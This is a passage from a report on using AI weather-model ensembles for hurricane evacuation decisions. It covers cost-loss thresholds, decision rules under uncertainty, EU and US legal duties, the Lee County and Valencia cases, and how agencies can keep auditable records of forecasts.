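| Heat | Protect vulnerable people or not | Similar | 10 days ahead: up to 9% lower where harm begins at high temperatures |
| Wind power | How much power to promise, or switch off | Very similar beyond one day | Slightly lower |

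A small change in the frost task can reverse the models' ranking, so one farmer should prefer the AI ensemble and another the physics-based one. CRPS adds up errors over the whole range of temperatures, while each farmer cares about errors near one temperature. The wind-power task used almost the whole range of wind speeds, which may be why the two models performed about equally well.

Raeth and Ludwig also measured decision calibration, which means that users' average loss equals the loss the forecast led them to expect. In the earlier example of an overconfident ensemble, the official expects to lose 50 by not ordering an evacuation but loses 200 on average, a gap of 150. An emergency manager could understand that gap more easily than a CRPS.

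But the study calculated the gap for each case separately before averaging, which can favour overconfident forecasts. Suppose the true chance of losing 1,000 is 10 per cent. An official who sees a correct forecast of 10 per cent expects to lose 100 but actually loses either nothing or 1,000, so the gap averages 180. A forecast of zero leads to the same decision, but its gap averages only 100. The costs in the table are therefore better evidence than the gaps.

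The researchers invented the cost functions because they could find none published by real users. They also scored the two ensembles against different estimates of the real weather, which could favour one of them. None of the tasks involved a hurricane. The study is a good reason to test models on the evacuation decision itself, but it does not show which model a county should use.

Such a test has to use the quantity that officials act on. According to WMO's *Beyond the Cone*, probabilities are most valuable when agencies design them for specific decisions. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a day's minimum temperature, which is often lower than the lowest temperature in a few snapshots of that day. Similarly, the strongest wind in six-hourly snapshots can be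 weaker than the true peak. A hurricane moving at 12 knots travels 72 nautical miles between snapshots, so its strongest winds could cross a town without appearing there in any of them. An agency that does not estimate the winds between snapshots will give the town too low a probability of experiencing them.

### Putting a price on lives

Many people object that the cost-loss rule weighs lives against money. *Assessing economic value of skilled tropical cyclone forecasts at sites* (Gulati, Sampson and colleagues, 2026) includes injuries in such a calculation. According to FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), the model also includes evacuation costs and the long-term loss of public trust.

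The usual reply is that any threshold already implies a price for a life. Lederer quotes an often-cited cost of $1 million per mile of evacuated coast, so evacuating 30 miles would cost $30 million. Suppose the order would save 60 lives if the storm surge came. Officials who would order an evacuation at a 10 per cent chance of the surge expect to save six lives, so they are willing to spend $5 million on each. If they would not order one at 5 per cent, when they would expect to save three, they are unwilling to spend $10 million on each. Refusing to name a figure only makes it harder to notice when officials value one town's residents less than another's.

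That reply shows that officials make a trade-off, but not that they make the right one. An official who dislikes putting a dollar value on life can instead ask how many unnecessary evacuations the community would accept to avoid missing one that was needed. A 15 per cent threshold corresponds to about 5.7 (85 divided by 15). Elected leaders could debate that number in public before the season. Experiments could also reveal the thresholds officials use now. Most research in this field tests the public, but *Determining hurricane evacuations* (Dormady, Fasano and colleagues, 2023) studied how emergency managers and other public safety leaders choose when and where to evacuate.

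### Deaths caused by evacuating

Evacuations can kill people even if the storm misses. According to Domestic Preparedness, dozens of people died during the evacuation of Houston before Hurricane Rita in 2005, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire.

Officials should count these deaths when deciding whether to order an evacuation. If evacuating zones A and B would cause two deaths on average and prevent 40 in a surge, the order saves lives overall when the chance of surge is above 2/40, or 5 per cent. Zone C is further inland. If evacuating it would also cause two deaths but prevent only four, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. An official who considered only one order for all three zones would calculate a threshold of 4/44, or 9 per cent, and could send the residents of zone C into more danger than they would face at home.

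Domestic Preparedness likewise says that officials can often evacuate specific areas or move people to safer buildings within the city. Hospitals and nursing homes need a separate calculation because moving frail patients is more dangerous than moving healthy people.

### People who cannot leave

The average cost of evacuating can obscure differences between households. A hotel room that only inconveniences one family can use up a month of another's savings, and some households have no car. Plan Hillsborough's *Storm Evacuation Forecast & Shelter-in-Place Scenarios Study* (2022) examined how well households below the poverty line in a Florida county could reach public transport on ordinary days and during an evacuation.

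The cost-loss rule can make this inequality worse if it is applied mechanically. If 30 per cent of the people at risk cannot leave, an order prevents a loss of 700 instead of 1,000. With the cost still at 150, the threshold rises from 15 to 21 per cent. If a poor district and a richer one both faced a 20 per cent chance of the same surge, the rule would justify an evacuation order only for the richer one.

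The problem is that the list of options leaves out an evacuation order with buses and a free shelter. If these added 20 to the cost and raised the prevented loss to 950, the threshold would fall to 18 per cent and the order would be worthwhile. The county has to arrange the buses before the storm, so it should do this calculation when it writes its evacuation plan. Officials can also give more weight to costs that fall on poor households, but they should publish the weights.

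### The effect on the next order

An unnecessary evacuation may make people less likely to obey the next order, though the evidence for this is mixed. The rule can include the effect. Let F be the future loss from a false alarm and M the future loss of trust from failing to order before a storm that strikes. The threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{C+F}{L+F+M}$$

If a false alarm would lead 5 per cent of residents to ignore the next order that matters, F is about 50. With M at zero, this raises the threshold from 15 to 19 per cent. People may also lose trust in officials who failed to warn them. If M is 100, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

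Fear of false alarms therefore justifies a somewhat higher threshold, but not waiting until a strike is nearly certain. With M at zero, the threshold would reach 50 per cent only if F were 700, which would mean that one false alarm destroyed most of the benefit of the next order.

### When nobody trusts the probability

All these calculations need a probability, but there may be no reliable one for a record-breaking storm. Decision theorists disagree about what to do in that case.

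One rule, minimax, ignores probabilities and picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss is 150 with an order and 1,000 without one, so the rule favors an order. Leonard Savage's version compares regrets, meaning the extra loss from making the wrong choice. The regret is 150 for an unnecessary order and 850 for a missing one, so his version also favors an order.

Both rules would require officials to evacuate the coast for every tropical storm with any chance of striking it. They also depend on which worst cases the official considers. If the surge could catch evacuees in their cars and raise the loss to 1,200, the worst case would be worse with an order than without one, and an official following minimax would not issue it.

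A more moderate approach uses a range of probabilities. Suppose the raw ensemble gives 5 per cent, but its record in strong storms suggests that the true figure could be as high as 20. Under Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 rule, the official judges each option by its worst expected result within that range. Without an order, the worst expected loss is 200, which is more than the order's cost of 150, so the official orders the evacuation.

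A Bayesian official would instead average the probabilities in the range. If 5 and 20 per cent are equally plausible, the average is 12.5 per cent and the expected loss is 125, so the official does not order an evacuation. For a single decision, the width of the range does not affect this official's choice as long as the average stays the same.

The argument for the cautious rule is that nobody can defend the equal weights, and weights that make the probability too low have much worse consequences than weights that make it too high. But under the cautious rule the decision depends entirely on the top of the range, which may be even harder to defend. An adviser who raises the top from 14 to 16 per cent can trigger an evacuation with almost no new evidence.

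In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg proposed a compromise that combines the best estimate with the worst case and gives the worst case more weight when confidence in the estimate is low. In this example, the official would order an evacuation if the worst case got at least a third of the weight. The agency should choose the worst case's weight before the season, as with the weight on an old model's record, so that nobody can adjust it to fit a decision already made.

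The choice of rule matters only if the range includes the threshold. If the chance is between 20 and 40 per cent, an official following a Bayesian, cautious or compromise rule would order an evacuation once waiting is no longer an option. If the range does include the threshold, finding out which end is right can lower the expected cost. An official who knew whether the true chance was 5 or 20 per cent would face an expected cost of 50 or 150, an average of 100, compared with 125 without that knowledge. Checking the model's calibration in strong storms could therefore be worth up to 25 each time such a storm approaches, a sixth of the cost of an evacuation.

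## What must an agency be able to show afterwards?

No law in the European Union or the United States appears to require a weather agency to explain why an AI model made a particular forecast. But after past disasters, courts, investigators and reporters asked what officials knew, when they knew it and why they did not act sooner. An agency can answer those questions much more easily if it saved the evidence at the time.

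### Does the EU AI Act require explanations?

Bröcker and colleagues write that the law will require explainability in AI systems. They cite recital 27 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. *Recital 27* lists seven ethical principles from 2019, including transparency, and calls them "non-binding".

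The Act does not regulate weather forecasting in particular, because its heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems and weather forecasting is not on the high-risk list. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for ECMWF, but they give a weaker reason, that issuing weather warnings is a matter for sovereign states. The Act has no exemption for weather services, and it covers public authorities that use AI as well as companies that supply it.

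The closest entry on that list covers AI that classifies emergency calls, or that dispatches emergency services or decides which calls they answer first. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of where forecasting ends and dispatching begins:

| AI system | The Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Identifies flood-prone areas or models how a wildfire could spread | Not high-risk |
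| Interprets flood or fire risk in advance, so that commanders can decide where to station crews | On the list, but exempt because it only prepares a decision that people check |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send staff | High-risk |

An AI hurricane model belongs in the first row, and a program that used its forecasts to decide where to send rescue boats would probably belong in the last. The status of a program that recommends an evacuation order to the public is unclear, because the Commission's examples for emergency services don't include one. *Adoption of Ethical Principles for Machine Learning in the Meteorological Domain* (Benn-Maksimovic, Schmidt and Mahendran, 2026) also points out that the Act might cover products built on a forecast even where it does not cover the forecast itself.

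The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are a draft that was open for public consultation until 23 July 2026. Courts will ultimately decide what the EU AI Act means.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

If a system is high-risk, three articles matter most for a later review:

- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically while it runs.
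- **Article 13** requires the provider to give users instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output.
- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it.

Article 86 comes closest to the duty that Bröcker and colleagues describe. For most kinds of high-risk system, it gives people a right to an explanation when an official uses the system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The official has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is much easier than explaining what happened inside a neural network.

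The main duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. A system already in use by then does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, which could happen with a new model version. If the system is meant for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

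European weather services may adopt similar rules voluntarily, as Mahendran and colleagues recommend. In *Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning*, Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) grade their guidelines for developers by importance. Under these guidelines, developers must track versions of both the model and its training data, and must publish notes with each release. They should store training logs for auditors. Explanation methods such as heat maps rank lower, as something developers "could" consider. This ranking suits an evacuation review because nobody can investigate a forecast without knowing which model produced it.

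### The power to order an evacuation in Florida

Section 252.36 of Florida's statutes lets the governor "direct and compel" the evacuation of any threatened area if the governor considers it necessary to preserve life. Section 252.38 lets a county declare a local emergency for seven days at a time and take prudent action to protect residents. The legal definition of an emergency includes the threat of one, so officials can act on a forecast. Neither section sets a minimum probability or names a forecast model. Ignoring an evacuation order is a misdemeanour, though prosecutions are rare.

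Since 2021, Florida has required counties to tailor many emergency orders narrowly, but that rule does not apply to orders for hurricanes and other weather emergencies.

A resident could still challenge an evacuation order under the US Constitution. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, residents of Dade County challenged a night curfew. In *Smith v. Avino* (1996), a federal appeals court asked only whether officials had acted in good faith and had some factual basis for thinking the curfew necessary. A court would probably review an evacuation order similarly. The forecast that officials saw would supply the factual basis, as long as it had been saved.

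### Immunity for discretionary decisions

Government immunity is another obstacle for families who sue over a late evacuation order. Florida lets people sue the government for ordinary negligence, but in *Commercial Carrier v. Indian River County* (1979) the state's supreme court kept immunity for basic policy decisions. That immunity probably covers the choice of whether and when to evacuate a coast, though it doesn't cover careless driving of an evacuation bus.

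Federal forecasters have similar protection. In November 1980 several lobstermen drowned in a storm off Cape Cod that the National Weather Service had failed to forecast. Their families blamed a broken weather buoy, and a trial court ruled in their favour. An appeals court reversed that ruling in *Brown v. United States* (1986), because the law protects the policy choices involved in running a forecasting service.

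An agency can weaken this protection by writing its own rules too strictly. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the federal immunity does not apply when a policy specifies exactly what officials must do and they fail to do it. Florida courts similarly distinguish between making a policy and carrying it out.

If a county sets its evacuation threshold before the season and its plan requires the manager to order an evacuation at 15 per cent, a manager who waits until 20 per cent may have broken a rule instead of exercising judgement. The county could adopt 15 per cent as a guide and require the manager to write down the reason for departing from it. This would keep most of the benefit of a public threshold, although the county's lawyers should check the wording.

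Immunity can end a lawsuit, but it does not stop an auditor, a legislature or a newspaper from investigating.

### American rules on AI guidance

In April 2025 the White House budget office set rules for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them and provide human oversight. The rules do not apply to counties. NOAA does not appear to have published a standard for how well calibrated an AI model must be before hurricane forecasters rely on it.

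NOAA could argue that its hurricane models are not high-impact, because forecasters weigh them against other guidance before they write the official forecast. That argument would be weaker if NOAA calculated its public wind probabilities directly from the members of DeepMind's ensemble, a method it has been testing. A county might then base an evacuation order mainly on an AI model's output, with less human judgement in between.

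### Lee County and Hurricane Ian

No major inquiry has yet examined an evacuation that relied on an AI weather model. The two cases below show what people ask after a disaster, though neither was a failure of an AI model.

Hurricane Ian came ashore in Lee County, south-west Florida, on the afternoon of 28 September 2022. The National Hurricane Center's report on the storm attributes 41 deaths to storm surge, 36 of them in Lee County.

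New York Times reporters compared Lee County's emergency plan with the forecasts its officials had received. Under the plan, officials would consider evacuating zone A if there was a 10 per cent chance of surge more than six feet above ground. By Sunday night, forecasts gave much of the Fort Myers and Cape Coral area a 10 to 40 per cent chance of surge that high. Other counties on the same coast ordered evacuations on Monday. Lee County waited to see how the forecast changed overnight and issued its first order on Tuesday morning.

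Officials defended the timing by noting that on Monday the centre of the forecast cone was further north, towards Tampa Bay, and later moved south. This helps explain why they hesitated, but it does not answer the criticism, because the plan's trigger was the chance of surge, not the forecast track.

Waiting could still have been reasonable if a Tuesday order left people enough time to get out. To show that, the county would need a note written on Monday explaining what it expected to learn overnight, how many people could still leave on Tuesday, and why it was departing from the plan. An earlier order might not have saved everyone who died, because some residents stay even when officials tell them to leave.

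### The Valencia floods

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. About 185 mm of rain fell in one hour at Turís, a Spanish record. AEMET, the national weather agency, had issued a red warning, its highest level, at about 7:30 that morning. The regional government sent an alert to mobile phones at 8:11 p.m., after the water had trapped many of the victims.

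Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, an investigating judge in the town of Catarroja, has been examining what happened in between. In March 2025 she named Salomé Pradas, the former regional minister responsible for emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, her former deputy, as suspects. Being a suspect in a Spanish investigation is not a finding of guilt. The judge considered the alert late, its content mistaken and the deaths avoidable. The message advised against travelling but did not include an instruction to move to an upper floor. She was still hearing witnesses in early 2026.

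The dispute over responsibility is largely about who sent which information and when. The defence has blamed the river authority, which sent no email about rising water in the Poyo ravine for about two and a half hours in the afternoon. Its next email, at 6:43 p.m., reported a flow of 1,686 cubic metres per second. The judge did not accept that this gap excused the regional government, because the red warning and calls from flooded towns had come in earlier. She also declined to make the heads of AEMET and the river authority suspects.

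The judge needed to know when each warning was issued, when somebody read it, and why the alert took until the evening. A heat map of a weather model would not have helped with any of this. In a flash flood, the decision often depends on a river gauge, so the record has to include the gauge readings as well as the forecast.

### A decision record for an invented county

Cordgrass County is an invented county on the Gulf coast. Its clearance time is 30 hours, and forecasters expect tropical-storm-force winds at 3 p.m. on Thursday, so the last moment for an order that gets everyone out is 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The county orders zone A to leave at 8:20 a.m. that day. Its record could look like this:

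| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Official forecast issued 4:00 a.m., read 4:05; meeting 7:00; order signed 8:20; phone alert sent 8:31 | What did officials know, and how quickly did they act? |
| Model version | Identifiers for the AI model's weights, code and storm tracker, and for the surge model | Which systems produced the figures? |
| Initial conditions | ECMWF's estimate for 1:00 a.m., with aircraft data up to 12:40 | How old was the information? |
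| Full ensemble | Storm forecasts from all 1,000 AI members; 800 simulated surges, of which 176 put at least three feet of water in zone A | Is 22 per cent the right count, and how bad could it get? |
| Calibration evidence | Danger followed 9 of 38 past surge forecasts of 15 to 30 per cent, each for a different storm | Why believe the 22 per cent? |
| Human changes | Official track 20 miles west of the AI ensemble mean, with the forecaster's reason; no change by the county | Who altered the forecast, and why? |
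| Threshold | 15 per cent, adopted as a guide in May | Why act at 22 per cent? |
| Alternatives considered | Wait for the 10 a.m. forecast; include zone B, where the chance was 6 per cent | Why then, and why only zone A? |

The last row assumes, as in the earlier examples, that an order costs 150 and would prevent a loss of 1,000. If the county waited for the 10 a.m. forecast and signed an order at 10:30, it would have 28.5 hours, enough for 95 per cent of people to leave. The chance of surge is 22 per cent and, in the county's experience, usually moves by about 5 percentage points between forecasts, so it would probably be 17 or 27 per cent at 10 a.m. The county would order an evacuation in either case. Waiting would therefore cost 150 for the order plus 22 per cent of the 50 in losses it would not prevent, or 161.

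If the chance usually moved by 10 points rather than 5, waiting would have cost about 143, slightly less than ordering at once. The auditor should therefore ask for the evidence for the 5-point figure.

The record also shows a weakness in the county's case. Nine events in 38 forecasts is a rate of 24 per cent, but the 95 per cent range runs from 13 to 39 per cent, so the true chance could have been below the 15 per cent threshold. The county can reply that its best estimate was well above the threshold and that it had no time to collect better evidence. A critic may disagree, but the record gives both sides the same figures to argue from.

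The record contains the forecaster's reason for changing the track, but no other explanation of why the AI model put the storm where it did. It also does not show whether residents received the alert or how many left. The county would need phone-network reports and traffic counts to establish this.

Completing the record need not take an emergency manager much time as a hurricane approaches. Software can save the first five fields automatically, the Center already publishes its forecasters' reasoning, and the county sets its threshold months in advance, so the manager only has to write a few sentences about the alternatives.

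A detailed record gives opponents something to attack, as a lawyer may point out, but a county without one leaves others to explain its decision. In Lee County, reporters could reconstruct the case against waiting from the emergency plan and archived forecasts. The case for waiting depended on what officials were thinking on Monday, which is much harder to prove later without notes.

### Saving 1,000 forecasts

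A large AI ensemble takes up a lot of storage. WeatherNext Cyclones covers the globe with about a million grid points. If an agency saves 84 values at each point for all 60 steps of a forecast, using four bytes per value, one ensemble member takes up about 21 gigabytes and a thousand members take up 21 terabytes. Saving four runs a day during the five days a storm approaches would take about 420 terabytes.

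The agency can keep only the storm forecasts and still recount how many members predicted hurricane-force wind in a town. Each member's forecast has about 20 numbers per step for the storm's position, strength and size, so all 1,000 members take up about 5 megabytes.

The agency can save the data needed to recreate the global maps instead of the maps themselves. It needs the two starting snapshots (about 0.7 gigabytes), the 32 random numbers for every step of every member (about 8 megabytes), a record of which of the four networks each member used, and one copy of the trained weights. An auditor who reruns the model with this data should get nearly the same forecasts.

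A rerun may not match the original forecast exactly, because different chips can round numbers differently and these tiny differences can grow over a 15-day forecast. Schmidt and colleagues advise developers to document the hardware and any code that depends on it. An agency should rerun a few ensemble members within days of the storm, while the original system still exists, and compare them with the saved forecasts.

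Each saved file should have a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. If the agency publishes the fingerprints on the day, it can later prove that nobody edited the forecast after the storm, without having to publish the forecast itself.

### When a company owns the model

Google DeepMind released the code and weights for WeatherNext Cyclones in August 2026, which makes an independent rerun possible. An auditor still has to check that the released weights are the ones used during the storm, which is another use for a fingerprint. The release does not oblige the company to publish the next version.

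With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer. A court can let experts examine a trade secret under a confidentiality order, but that takes time, and no order can bring back a version that the company has deleted. A public agency has most influence before it signs the contract. It could require the company to:

- keep every version used in an official forecast for a fixed number of years
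- give notice before it changes or retires a version
- let an independent auditor rerun past forecasts
- hand over the storm forecasts from every member, with permission to publish them after the event.

Bröcker and colleagues give another reason for outside access. Any supplier of forecasts, public or private, has an incentive to overrate them, for instance by choosing the variables and periods on which they do best. Bröcker and colleagues suggest independent reports on each model, similar to consumer product tests. Schmidt and colleagues recommend that developers keep a list of which users rely on which version. A developer that discovers a fault in July could then warn the affected agencies before the peak of the hurricane season.

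These terms would cost money and might put off some companies. Without them, an agency could reasonably use a closed model as one source among several, but it would have a weaker case for relying on that model alone, because it could not show afterwards how the model produced the probability.

### Judging the decision without knowing the outcome

People can judge an agency unfairly even when its record is complete, because those who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was predictable. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested it in 1995 with a case about flooding. Some participants were asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and about three-quarters decided that the flood was too unlikely to justify it. Others saw parallel evidence but learned that the flood had happened, and a majority of them judged the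 city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning participants about the bias made no significant difference.

A better remedy is to hide the outcome. An agency could remove the names and dates from the record, give it to reviewers from another state, and ask what they would have ordered. Famous storms would be hard to disguise, so the agency should mix in less familiar ones.

The agency should also review decisions that nobody complained about. Suppose officials order an evacuation only when the chance of danger is at least 15 per cent, and they decline to do so in 50 cases where the chance is 10 per cent. Danger will follow in about five of them. If an inquiry looks only at those five, the policy will look reckless, because every case it sees is a disaster without an evacuation order. An auditor who looks at all 50 can check whether danger followed about one time in ten and whether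 officials applied the threshold consistently.
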